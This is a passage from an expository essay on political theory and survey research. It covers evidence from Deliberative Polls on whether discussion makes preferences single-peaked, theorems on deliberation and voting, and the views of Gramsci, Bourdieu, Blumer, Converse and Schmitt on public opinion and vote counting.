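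Most of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send a balanced briefing to those who agree to take part, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, put questions to panels of experts who disagree, and then answer the original interview questions again.

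List and colleagues used nine of these polls, in which participants had ranked the options on thirteen issues. Six polls were for electricity companies in Texas. The others covered the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. On average, the share of participants who fitted the best line rose by 0.10. The table groups the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention they had already received. The last two columns compare participants who knew less at the end with those who knew more, on the ten issues for which the researchers could also test factual knowledge.

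| Salience | Issues | Share before | Share after | Change, less informed | Change, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.13 | +0.21 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.11 | +0.08 |

The largest change was on revenue sharing, where the proportion rose from 0.52 to 0.80. Very few people had thought about that question beforehand, and its options have a natural order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. On all ten issues with a knowledge test, the increase was greater among the better informed, which suggests that participants were not just copying others.

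On nine of the thirteen issues, participants agreed less on their first choice after discussion. List and colleagues measured this agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn people share a first choice. In one of the Texas polls, 103 of the 149 people who named a first choice at the start chose renewable energy. After the weekend, 65 out of 224 chose it, and 115 put conservation first. Agreement on first choices in that poll fell from 0.52 to 0.37, while the share of people whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

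Riker had already accepted that discussion could give voters a common view of an issue and so prevent cycles, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". The pattern by salience seems to support him. List and colleagues reply that salience and importance are different, since many important questions get little attention and some trivial ones get a lot. Revenue sharing between rich and poor towns is a fair example of an important question that most people ignore.

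All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before the discussion began, so these results include no case in which discussion produced a winner where there had been none. Its main effect on the result in these groups was to change the winner, which it did on eight issues. List and colleagues claim only that discussion makes cycles less likely across a range of circumstances, and their simulations show that cycles become rarer as more people's preferences fit one line.

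### Was it the discussion?

Participants in a Deliberative Poll also read the briefing, follow the news and argue with their families before they arrive. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of group discussion from these influences with an experiment inside the New Haven poll. They randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other half to do the reverse. Everyone answered the questions before the weekend, at the midpoint and at the end.

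By the midpoint, the share of people whose views on revenue sharing fitted one line had risen by 0.21 in the groups that had discussed it and by 0.07 in the groups that had discussed the airport. After the groups swapped topics, the share rose by 0.21 in those that had just discussed revenue sharing and fell by 0.02 in the others. This is very good evidence that discussion caused most of the change. Opinions on the airport moved much less, and the groups that discussed it first hardly differed from the rest. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so most people had probably already heard the arguments about the airport.

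Much larger experiments have since tested whether discussion changes minds. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta in 2022 and 2023, with data on 6,342 and 1,529 people. The organisers randomly assigned people either to discuss the issues in small groups or only to answer the surveys. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10.

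Goyal and colleagues looked at whether people changed places relative to one another. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8 and end at 4, 5 and 6. Their views are closer together but in the same order, so they may just have drifted towards the middle. If they end at 6, 5 and 4 instead, the final spread is the same, but the first and third have changed sides. Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Ignoring ties, it is the number of pairs of people who keep their order minus the number who reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs.

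On 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023, the correlation was lower among people who had discussed the issues than among those who had not. This is strong evidence against the view that political discussion doesn't change people's opinions. A lower correlation could also mean that people answered more carelessly the second time, but carelessness should also affect those who only took the surveys.

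Those people's views came closer together anyway. Answering the same questions twice seems to reduce disagreement, so without a comparison group, researchers could easily attribute that convergence to discussion. This is a reason to trust the New Haven experiment more than the other before-and-after comparisons. The two Meta polls cannot replace it as a test of meta-agreement because people rated proposals individually instead of ranking them.

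Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions among American students. Groups in which more people spoke in favour of a proposal moved further towards it. Members who had not spoken on the proposal showed the same pattern a little less strongly. The link was stronger where speakers gave examples and reasons, but not comparably stronger where they said something new. The study does not prove that the reasons changed people's minds, because it had no control group and a proposal with better arguments may attract both more support and more reasons.

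### Whose opinion is it afterwards?

A Deliberative Poll aims to find out what people would think if they knew more and had talked it over, rather than what they think now. At the start of the Australian poll, 69 of 330 participants wanted a republic with a president appointed by parliament. By the end, 209 of the 327 who named a first choice wanted this. About 55 per cent of voters rejected the same proposal in the 1999 referendum. Both counts may be accurate, since the participants had spent a weekend on the question and other voters had not.

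In *Introduction*, an essay on the prospects of deliberative democracy, Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) ask whether deliberative institutions could provide "more authentic public will formation". It is difficult to call the participants' view the authentic one, because the public never formed it. Someone who voted against the republic can reasonably say that nobody knows how a weekend's discussion would have affected her opinion. The samples are also partly self-selected. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended, and they were somewhat better educated than those who stayed away.

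Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed in 2002 that a whole country should hold a "deliberation day". *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated moderation could spread some of the benefits more cheaply. A nationwide discussion would remove the objection about sampling, but it is still unknown whether it would also bring the electorate's preferences closer to lying along a single line.

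### Disputes that do not fit one line

Jonathan Aldred objects that many issues have several dimensions. Two of the Texas polls support him. Participants in each ranked five broad goals for electricity supply. Both lists included low cost and a clean environment, and one also included avoiding power cuts. Even after a weekend of discussion, the best ordering of the goals along a single line fitted the rankings of only 36 per cent of participants in one poll and 33 per cent in the other. There is no obvious reason to expect a better fit, since people can care about the environment and about power cuts without placing either between the other and low cost.

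Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker condition, which he called value restriction, also prevents cycles. It holds if, among every three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet it because nobody ranks the middle of three options on the shared line last, but a group can also meet it without sharing a line.

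The proof is short if voters have no ties in their rankings. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter. A voter in the first two majorities must rank the options x, y, z. A voter in the second and third must rank them y, z, x, and a voter in the third and first must rank them z, x, y. Together, these three voters put every option in every position. So if there is an option that no voter ranks in a certain position, the cycle cannot exist.

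The trustees' rankings before the surveyor came are an example. Ada ranked the options roof, piano, bank; Ben ranked them roof, bank, piano; and Cleo ranked them piano, bank, roof. Each option was last on somebody's list, so no arrangement of the options along a line fitted all three rankings. But nobody put the bank first, and the majority preferences did not form a cycle.

Sen's condition is less helpful for large electorates, because among a million people each possible ranking will probably be held by someone. It is also harder to see why discussion would produce it. Talking about cost and the environment might well lead people to arrange power stations along a line, but it is less clear what discussion would persuade everyone never to rank one particular option in the middle.

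Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement demands more than it first appears to, and that once its requirements are spelled out, it leaves little room for pluralism. The three steps support this. People must agree on which consideration matters, which is often what political opponents disagree about most. They must also agree on the facts that determine where each option stands on that consideration.

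Even then, their preferences may not be single-peaked. A New Haven resident might think a small airport wastes money and that the city should either expand or close it. She understands that keeping the present service lies between the two, but she ranks it last. In the trustees' example, Cleo could likewise accept that the roof lies between enjoyment and security and still dislike it most, because she thinks a patched roof would give the village too little of either.

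List and colleagues' argument does not require perfect agreement, because even partial agreement makes cycles less likely. But their evidence for meta-agreement is indirect. They found that more people's rankings fitted a line after discussion, but they did not ask participants what they thought the dispute was about.

David van Mill argues that open discussion may even create cycles. If anyone can raise any consideration, people's preferences may become more varied. If someone controls the discussion tightly enough to prevent this, it is no longer free and equal. The surveyor's visit to the village hall, for example, left Ben better informed but also created the trustees' cycle.

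Computer simulations support this under some conditions. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* finds that discussion tends to make a group's consistent preferences inconsistent when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Real groups in the New Haven and Texas polls did better, but they had moderators, balanced briefings and a day or two to talk, which most groups do not.

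### Polarisation and domination

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that discussion can push people towards extremes. If everyone in a group already leans one way, they mostly hear arguments for that side, and a mildly conservative group may become strongly conservative. Deliberative Polls reduce this danger by mixing people at random. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, in which about as many reported that discussion increased polarisation as that it reduced it. In a recent experiment, described in *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe compared like-minded and mixed groups deciding how to share money and found that discussion moderated people's preferences. Sunstein's effect occurs in some settings but does not seem to be universal.

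A group can also be both polarised and single-peaked. Suppose 49 voters rank L, M, R, 48 rank R, M, L, and three rank M, L, R. Their preferences are single-peaked because nobody ranks M last. M beats L by 51 to 49 and R by 52 to 48, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only three voters rank it first. The voters may agree entirely on what the dispute is about, but calling M the opinion of the group would still seem odd to the other 97.

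Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders raised a different worry in the 1990s. People who are used to speaking in meetings and good at making calm, general arguments are often richer, better educated, male or white, and others tend to defer to them. If their arguments prevail because of how they sound, discussion gives more influence to people who already have more, and the equal votes at the end hide this. For example, Cleo might rank the roof higher because Ben talks like an engineer.

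List's definition partly addresses this, since it counts stories and personal experience as substantive discussion. Organisers can also limit how long anyone speaks. The online platform in the Meta polls puts speakers in a queue and gives each up to 45 seconds, though equal time does not guarantee equal influence.

*Deliberative Distortions?* tests directly whether groups moved towards the attitudes that their more advantaged members held at the start. Across 21 Deliberative Polls and 2,601 group-issue pairs, it found no strong or regular movement of this kind, and no strong tendency to polarise. This is reassuring about carefully moderated events, but it is much weaker evidence about parish meetings, where the chair has no training.

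Even benign influence matters because it weakens the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem needs. Suppose discussion raises each of 101 voters' chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.65, but the voters now form five blocs of about twenty, each following a different independent speaker. The majority's chance of being right falls from 0.84 to 0.76, even though each voter has become more reliable. Rousseau's rule that citizens should not communicate before voting makes some sense in this case, but it would also stop voters from sharing useful information, as Ben did about the rafters.

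### Models of talking and then voting

Economists have asked when people would tell the truth in such a discussion. List describes a model in which twelve jurors must vote unanimously to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each juror has an independent clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99 per cent.

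When conviction must be unanimous, the vote of a juror whose clue points to innocence matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they vote honestly, there are eleven clues for guilt against her one, and the probability of guilt is above 0.999. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own evidence. The others can reason in the same way, so a unanimous verdict may reveal very little about what the jurors saw.

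A frank discussion solves the problem. If the jurors pool their clues, they will all want to convict when at least nine of the twelve point to guilt and to acquit otherwise. None of them gains by lying, because they all want the same verdict on the same evidence. But if they have different standards of proof, a juror who would convict at 75 per cent certainty may claim to have seen signs of guilt to persuade the stricter ones. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that when jurors are unsure of one another's standards, a majority rule sometimes gives them reason to be honest. A unanimity rule is especially bad at encouraging honesty. So the rule for counting votes can affect what people say before they vote.

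List proved a more abstract result about what discussion can do to rankings. He treats it as a function that takes everyone's rankings beforehand and returns everyone's rankings afterwards, and he sets five conditions:

- The function works for every combination of initial rankings.
- Everyone ends with a proper ranking, without cycles.
- If everyone starts with the same ranking, they keep it.
- Each person's own initial ranking makes a difference to her final one in at least some cases.
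- Each person's final preference between two options depends only on what people initially thought of those two.

With three or more options, only one function meets all five, and it is the one under which nobody ever changes her mind.

This follows from Arrow's theorem. Ada's final ranking depends on everyone's initial rankings, just as the output of an aggregation rule does. The first, second and fifth conditions are Arrow's universal domain, collective ordering and independence. The third and fifth together give the Pareto principle, because if everyone prefers x to y, Ada must rank that pair as she would if everyone agreed on everything. By the theorem, one person's initial ranking always determines Ada's final one, and the fourth condition means that person must be Ada. The same argument applies to Ben and Cleo, so discussion changes no one's ranking.

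All three could adopt the majority view and meet every condition if there were only two options, but with three or more, adopting the majority view on each pair could leave each of them with cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The theorem is less damaging to deliberation than it sounds. The fifth condition forbids people to learn about one pair of options from what others think of a third, but most good discussions involve such learning. If Cleo hears that Ben ranks the bank first because the rafters are sound, she may think again about the roof and the piano. Without the condition, however, Ben could misstate his view of the bank to influence her views. Discussion also brings in information that no ranking contains, such as the surveyor's report. List warns that adding more to the input does not automatically avoid the problem, because a similar theorem holds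 for yes-or-no judgements.

Perote-Peña and Piggins (2012), in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, model both a discussion and the vote that follows it. They assume that three options have one correct ranking, and that at least one person starts with each of the six possible rankings. People talk in groups, and whenever group members disagree about two options, those who are right persuade those who are wrong. The only obstacle is that people will not join a group with anyone whose ranking is too far from their own.

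If people refuse to talk to anyone who disagrees with them, no procedure can guarantee the correct choice. If they will talk to people who differ from them on up to two of the three pairs of options, everyone eventually reaches the correct ranking, or at least a shared ranking with the best option on top. Almost any points rule then works. The interesting case is in between, when people will talk only to those who differ from them on a single pair.

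Suppose the correct ranking is X, Z, Y. Among 100 people, 30 initially rank the options Y, X, Z and 30 rank them Y, Z, X, while ten hold each of the other four rankings. They could meet first in groups that share a favourite and then in groups that share a last choice, or in the reverse order. The table shows how they would vote after each sequence of meetings.

| Groups meet by | Final rankings | Plurality elects | Fewest last places elects |
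|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite, then last choice | 60 Y, X, Z; 40 X, Z, Y | Y | X |
| Last choice, then favourite | 60 X, Z, Y; 40 Z, Y, X | X | Z |

In the first row, 60 people still prefer Y to the correct answer, even though the correct view prevailed in every argument they took part in, because they never met anyone who could have corrected them. Electing the option with the fewest last places gives the right result here, and Perote-Peña and Piggins prove that it always does after discussions in this order. For discussions in the other order, no points rule is always right. Plurality succeeds in the second row only because fewer than half the people ranked X last at the start.

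The assumptions strongly favour deliberation, since in real meetings the correct view often fails to persuade people. Even so, whether the group chooses correctly depends on who spoke to whom, which nobody could usually arrange in a free discussion. Both sets of final rankings are also single-peaked, with one option that nobody ranks last. That option is the right answer in the first row but not in the second, and a returning officer with only the ballots could not tell which discussion had taken place.

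## Opinion as the work of parties, classes and belief systems

Few people spend a weekend discussing public questions with a random sample of strangers. Most hear about politics from parties, newspapers, unions, churches and relatives, sources that usually favour a conclusion already. If Cleo votes for the piano because her choir decided months ago that it wanted one, her ranking was settled before any trustee spoke. Ideological accounts of opinion start from cases like hers and hold that parties, classes or belief systems produce and organise opinions before individuals vote. "Ideological" is a neutral term here.

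### Gramsci's defence of counting

The Italian communist leader Antonio Gramsci thought that opinions came from active minorities, but he still defended counting votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he wrote his best-known work, the *Prison Notebooks*, only after the Fascist authorities had jailed him. In one of the notes, *Number and Quality in Representative Régimes*, he answers the familiar complaint that elections give any idiot's opinion exactly as much weight as that of someone who devotes his best powers to the nation.

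Gramsci replies that opinions never have equal weight, because they don't arise spontaneously in each person. A small group, or sometimes one person, works out an idea, gives it a political form and spreads it. The vote comes at the end of this long process, and the total measures how well that minority has persuaded everyone else. An editor who convinces 10,000 readers casts only one ballot herself, but she has influenced 10,000 others. If people with her advantages still lose, Gramsci concludes that they are either inept or at odds with the national interest. He suggests that those who complain about counting votes would rather be made an elite by decree.

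This is a good answer to the elitists, but if it is right, a tally does not record separate judgements. It also fails to account for wealth, which Gramsci himself says has systematically falsified numerical consent. He finds it strange that critics of parliaments complain about equal votes instead. A vote total cannot show how much of a majority was won by good arguments and how much by ownership of the newspapers.

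Gramsci preferred a system in which people vote on programmes of immediate, concrete work and pledge to help carry them out, so that their consent stays active between elections. His translator takes this as an allusion to the Soviet system. Such consent takes more effort than marking a ballot. But someone whose vote makes them a kind of state functionary will find it hard to withdraw consent later, and Soviet voters could never vote the Communist Party out.

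### Silence and scale

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) objected to three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He had little quarrel with how French polling institutes drew their samples.

The first assumption affects how pollsters treat people who don't answer. In Bourdieu's example, 20 per cent of a sample favour President Pompidou's government, 50 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent do not reply. If a newspaper drops the people who did not reply and recalculates, the result becomes 29 per cent in favour and 71 per cent opposed. The government's deficit grows from 30 points to 43 without anyone changing an answer. Election officials do the same when they leave out blank ballots.

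Even if all the silent people had supported the government, it would only have tied in this poll. In a closer contest, leaving out the silent people can change which side wins. Suppose all 100 men in a sample answer and split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, while only 50 of the 100 women answer and split 18 to 32. The published figure is 52 per cent in favour. If the silent women would have split the same way as the women who answered, support in the whole sample is 48 per cent.

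In French surveys, Bourdieu found that women answered less often than men, and that the gap widened as questions became more political. Less educated people were more often silent on questions that required knowledge, but social classes differed little in how often they answered questions such as whether to punish children. People also fell silent when a question put them in conflict with themselves, as questions about Czechoslovakia did for Communist voters. Bourdieu would not have estimated the missing answers statistically, because he thought many silent people had inclinations they had never put into words. A crisis might turn those inclinations into opinions, which is why he thought polls predicted elections well in calm periods but failed during a crisis.

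The second assumption Bourdieu questions is that people who give the same answer mean the same thing by it. A far-left student in one of his studies distinguished 45 political positions to the left of a small socialist party, while a middle manager saw none. If both vote for a mainstream left-wing party, the student has compromised on dozens of distinctions, while the manager may simply have chosen "the left". Bourdieu says an election adds people who measure in centimetres to people who measure in kilometres. He goes too far when he infers that voting is a matter of chance, and he seems to know it, because he then asks why class still has some relation to the vote. Counting votes equally also doesn't require assuming that they all mean the same thing, but politicians do make that assumption when they claim that every supporter endorsed the same programme.

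### Who writes the question

Bourdieu's third assumption gives power to whoever writes the questions. He and his colleagues found more than 200 questions about education in the institutes' files since the student and worker revolt of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics should enter secondary schools, but rarely whether teachers should change the curriculum or their methods. The institutes asked more about education once it became a problem for the government, and they asked about the part that worried ministers.

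In an address to American pollsters' professional association, Lazarsfeld (1950) reported a similar complaint from some critics, who thought too much polling served private clients. A client who pays for a question has usually chosen its subject, even if the pollster words it fairly.

The choice of questions can determine what a whole class appears to think. American political sociologists had described working-class people as authoritarian, based on surveys in many countries. Bourdieu divided the questions into two groups. Support for change rose with social position on questions about sexual freedom in marriage or non-repressive schooling, but fell on questions about whether teachers may strike or should act in solidarity with other public employees. A pollster who asks only the first kind of question will therefore find a conservative working class, even though the upper class is more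 conservative on the second kind. One general question can also hide the answers to many others, as in the Ostrogorski paradox. Bourdieu thought it would take at least 60 questions to find out what lay behind people's opinion of one education minister.

Bourdieu suggests that a realistic survey would set out the positions of parties, unions and newspapers instead of using neutral wording. People would then place themselves among these positions, as they do in ordinary life. To show how groups influence people, he describes an experiment in which ten people compared two pieces of metal of equal length. The researchers then privately asked nine of them to say that the lengths differed. When the group answered again, the tenth person gave way and said the pieces no longer seemed quite the same. The experiment supports Bourdieu's claim that people form opinions under pressure from others, but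 it also raises a problem for his proposal, because the tenth person had been right when he answered alone.

### Blumer's archbishop

The sociologist Herbert Blumer had already made the argument about unequal influence to an American audience in December 1947. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, he argues that a society acts mainly through groups such as unions, companies and farmers' organisations. Their leaders take positions on the members' behalf, although many members may be indifferent and some may disagree without rebelling. A legislator receives letters, petitions and delegations, and judges how much support each has. Blumer defines public opinion as the pattern of views that reaches the people who must act on it.

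A poll does not show whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, whether anyone follows her lead, or whether she will act on her opinion after the interview. Blumer wanted researchers to start with decision-makers and trace the views that reach them back to their sources. Bourdieu similarly says that ministers respond more to telephone calls from the heads of elite colleges than to poll percentages.

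Blumer accepts that pollsters have predicted elections accurately but says this proves little, because voting is one of the few political acts in which separate individuals have equal weight. He compares it to buying toothpaste, which a random sample can also predict very well. Predicting such acts well does not show that a sample can measure the influence of a union or a church.

Blumer's account is convincing as a description of how governments hear opinion, but much less convincing as a definition of public opinion, because it excludes views that never reach anyone in power. Under his definition, the ten villagers who all secretly wanted to sell the hall would contribute nothing to public opinion until somebody complained to the trustees.

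### How far belief systems reach

Gramsci, Bourdieu and Blumer describe how organised groups shape opinion, but do little to measure how far that influence reaches. The political scientist Philip Converse measured this in the United States in the 1950s. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines a belief system as a set of ideas held together by constraint. Static constraint is how well a person's other opinions can be predicted from a known one. Dynamic constraint means that a change in one opinion leads the person to adjust related ones.

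Converse thought this constraint was mostly social, though a little of it is logical, as with the three incompatible referendum results on taxes, spending and the budget. A very small number of people assemble ideas into packages, and others learn from them which ideas go together, often without learning why. The packages can change a good deal over time. In Converse's day, the American temperance movement seemed to belong with the small-town Republican right, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

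To see how many people used such packages, Converse and his colleagues asked a national sample in 1956 what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates, and sorted the replies.

| How people judged parties and candidates | Whole sample | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| By an abstract scale, usually liberal to conservative | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| With some mention of such a scale, but little or doubtful use of it | 9% | 12% |
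| By which social groups would gain or lose | 42% | 45% |
| By good or bad times, or by a single policy | 24% | 22% |
| Without mentioning policy | 22.5% | 17.5% |

Four years later, the researchers asked directly what "liberal" and "conservative" meant. About 17 per cent gave a broad explanation and 37 per cent could give none. Many of the rest thought the difference was about whether the government should spend or save money.

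The public's answers to specific questions were also loosely connected. Converse compared the public with candidates for Congress in 1958. On a scale where 0 means no association, the average association between opinions on domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The average association between opinions on issues and party preference was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. This is evidence against the objection that ordinary people have organised beliefs but lack the vocabulary to describe them.

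People's beliefs were more organised when a question named a familiar group. Among the public, opinions on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had an association of 0.57, compared with 0.31 for a similar pair of questions among the candidates. One man in the sample called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for working men, but he also wanted private business to run housing and electric power. Converse was confident that the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good socialists believe. Bourdieu's preferred survey would include that information, and would record him as a conventional socialist. It is hard to say which answer would better represent his opinion.

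Converse's evidence supports Gramsci's claim that political ideas start with a few people, but not his claim that the final count measures how well those few have persuaded the rest. When Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952, commentators said the country had turned towards conservatism. But the Democrats who switched to him came disproportionately from the bottom two levels of the table, where hardly anyone thought in those terms. Better-informed Democrats who switched often worried that he would favour business, but voted for him because of his war record, his character and the hope that he would end the Korean War.

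Less informed voters also did not reliably follow better-informed people of their own class. If they had, class would have predicted votes about equally well at every level of the table. It predicted them much less well towards the bottom, except among women, who Converse thought tended to follow their husbands.

### Random answers or bad questions

Converse's most disputed finding came from interviewing the same people several times, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 congressmen in 20 would have taken the same side both times.

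He explained this with a model he called black-and-white. A share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random each time they are asked. If the random answers are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that a person takes the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a fixed opinion. A quarter of the others would still take the same side three times in a row by luck, and they would make up more than a third of the people who appeared to have a fixed opinion.

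The model also predicts that, if the two sides are equally popular, the correlation between answers in any two interviews is *s*, however far apart the interviews are. If people were gradually changing their minds instead, the correlation would fall with time. In a simple model of gradual change, a correlation of 0.3 between each interview and the next would give only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, between the first and the third. Converse found that the first interview predicted answers in the third just as accurately as the second interview did. His model fitted answers on the roles of government and private business almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of people had real opinions on that issue. It fitted the other issues less well, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

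But the same pattern would appear if everybody had a stable opinion and the questions measured it badly. Christopher Achen argued this in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), after finding that the errors were not much smaller among educated or interested people. Converse had anticipated the objection and found that people who had raised a subject without prompting gave far more stable answers on it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the subject.

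Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen's side in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) by averaging many questions on the same broad subject. If each question measures the same underlying attitude with a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* questions has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Ten questions with a reliability of 0.3 give an average with a reliability of 0.81. The averages they studied were much more stable than single answers, and could be almost as stable as party loyalty. This would not happen if people's answers to the separate questions had nothing in common, so it suggests that many voters have a general leaning on the economy or on morals, even if they answer any one question erratically, and voters in a referendum answer only one.

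More recent studies using repeated interviews partly support Converse. Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), used American and British surveys and found stable views mainly among people who knew which positions went together and agreed with their own party. They estimated that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans held stable views on many policy issues. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), found that when Americans' answers changed, they usually moved back later. This pattern fits people having settled leanings better than it fits them continually revising their views. The two findings can be reconciled, since a person can keep a leaning for years without giving the same answer every time.

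American beliefs have also become more organised since the 1950s. *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg, 2019) reports a dramatic rise in the share of voters whose beliefs show ideological constraint. *Peak Polarization?* (Abramowitz) finds that a single liberal-conservative dimension largely explains ordinary Americans' policy preferences in a 2020 survey. But *Uses and Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology* (Kalmoe, 2020) finds real coherence only in a minority, with weak or no organisation among everyone else. Converse's percentages are therefore probably out of date, but his distinction between a well-organised few and a loosely organised majority may still hold, because whole-sample results can hide such differences.

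The packages sometimes form outside the parties. Noel's *Ideology Reshaping Party* compares the alliances of ideas in political commentary with those of the two main American parties. By the 1950s, commentators had formed liberal and conservative camps that often cut across the parties, although the camps and parties now seem to match. This is close to the sequence Gramsci described, in which a small group develops an idea before a party organises a public around it.

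Even the few people whose opinions fit an ideology may be less consistent than they appear. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint in a sample of political elites. The elites' opinions matched an ideology at any one time, but a change in one opinion did not carry over to related ones. An experiment suggested that their opinions may match because others are more likely to scold elites for taking inconsistent positions. If so, social pressure may explain some of the consistency that people credit to reasoning.

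### Order from disorderly voters

Voters' combined preferences can be well organised even if most voters have loosely organised beliefs. Feld and Grofman (1988) show this in *Ideological Consistency as a Collective Phenomenon*, using the American electorate's preferences in 1980 among Edward Kennedy, Jimmy Carter, Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan. A high proportion of voters ranked the candidates in ways that did not fit a line from left to right, but the collective preferences were consistent with one.

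A collective ranking can fit a left-to-right line even when most voters' rankings don't. Of the 24 ways to rank four candidates, only eight fit the left-to-right line Kennedy, Carter, Ford, Reagan. Suppose ten voters hold each of the 24 rankings. Every one-to-one contest is then tied 120 to 120. Now add ten voters who rank the candidates from right to left. They break every tie, and the collective ranking becomes Reagan, Ford, Carter, Kennedy. This ranking fits the line, although 160 of the 250 voters hold rankings that don't.

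The pluses and minuses cancel here much as Rousseau seemed to have in mind. *Partial Single-Peakedness* (1986), an earlier paper by the same two political scientists, discusses simulations by Richard Niemi in which larger groups were more likely to have a consistent collective ranking.

Ideology can therefore make a collective result orderly without making most individuals' opinions orderly. Candidates help sustain this order by using ideological labels. Glazer and Grofman argue in *Why representatives are ideologists though voters are not* that these labels give voters useful information and that candidates' use of them is self-reinforcing, even if most voters do not think ideologically.

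But an orderly result may come from very few people. In the example, ten voters out of 250 determine the whole ranking. In a referendum with a million voters, 300,000 might have a real opinion and split 55 to 45, while the other 700,000 choose at random. The side with more real supporters leads by 30,000 votes among people with opinions, and the random votes will typically change that lead by fewer than 1,000. That side wins with about 51.5 per cent, and the result correctly shows what the people with opinions preferred.

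Random votes cancel out only while they are evenly balanced. If a slogan or a slanted question moves just 2.2 per cent of those 700,000 voters from one side to the other, the lead changes by 30,800, which reverses the result. So although a count can be very good at finding a weak signal in a large electorate, someone who controls a newspaper can very easily tip it towards the wrong result.

### Who speaks for the people

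If public opinion is something other than the sum of individual answers, somebody has to say what it is. Gramsci thinks a party gives it form, while Blumer thinks decision-makers judge which views have weight. Bourdieu relies largely on sociologists to interpret what people say. When working-class people say that success depends on talent, he thinks sociologists can tell that the school system has "mystified" them. All three thinkers give some people the authority to report an opinion that others may not recognise as their own.

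The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, took this idea in an authoritarian direction, holding that a dictator could be as democratic as a parliament. In the preface he added to *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy* in 1926, and again in *Constitutional Theory* (1928), he argued that the people exist politically only in public. He thought the secret ballot turns each citizen into a private person by isolating him in a booth, and that adding up millions of private opinions therefore cannot produce the will of the people. He believed an assembled crowd can express that will by acclamation, shouting its approval or rejection, and he saw modern public opinion as a continuation of this.

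Schmitt's premise is close to Bourdieu's complaint that surveys collect isolated opinions from individuals in private. Bourdieu drew very different conclusions, including that schools should teach everyone enough politics to form their own opinions, so the premise does not lead to dictatorship by itself. But it does remove one obstacle, because a leader who denies that vote totals represent the people no longer has to accept a total that goes against him.

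Acclamation gives people no formal way to say no. Someone who stays silent in a cheering crowd may be afraid, indifferent or tired, and the leader decides what the silence means. Rousseau had described the same problem in the Roman senate. Counting votes produces a number that opponents can cite against anyone who claims unanimous support, and a secret ballot lets them vote no without being identified.

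Two votes in Chile show how counting votes can fail or succeed in representing what people think. In 1978, the military ruler Augusto Pinochet held a vote on his government without electoral registers or free opposition, and announced that roughly three quarters had supported him. In 1988, he asked voters for eight more years in power. This time there were registers, legal opposition parties and observers who kept their own tally, and about 56 per cent of valid votes were against him. He could no longer claim majority support, and he left the presidency in 1990.

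The 1988 vote did not establish what Chileans wanted instead of Pinochet, because the campaign against him united more than a dozen parties that disagreed about a great deal. If opponents can campaign and check the figures, a count can refute a false claim about the people even when it does not show what they think. Defenders of counting need to claim only this much, and neither Bourdieu nor Blumer gives a good reason to reject it.

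### The pollsters' defence

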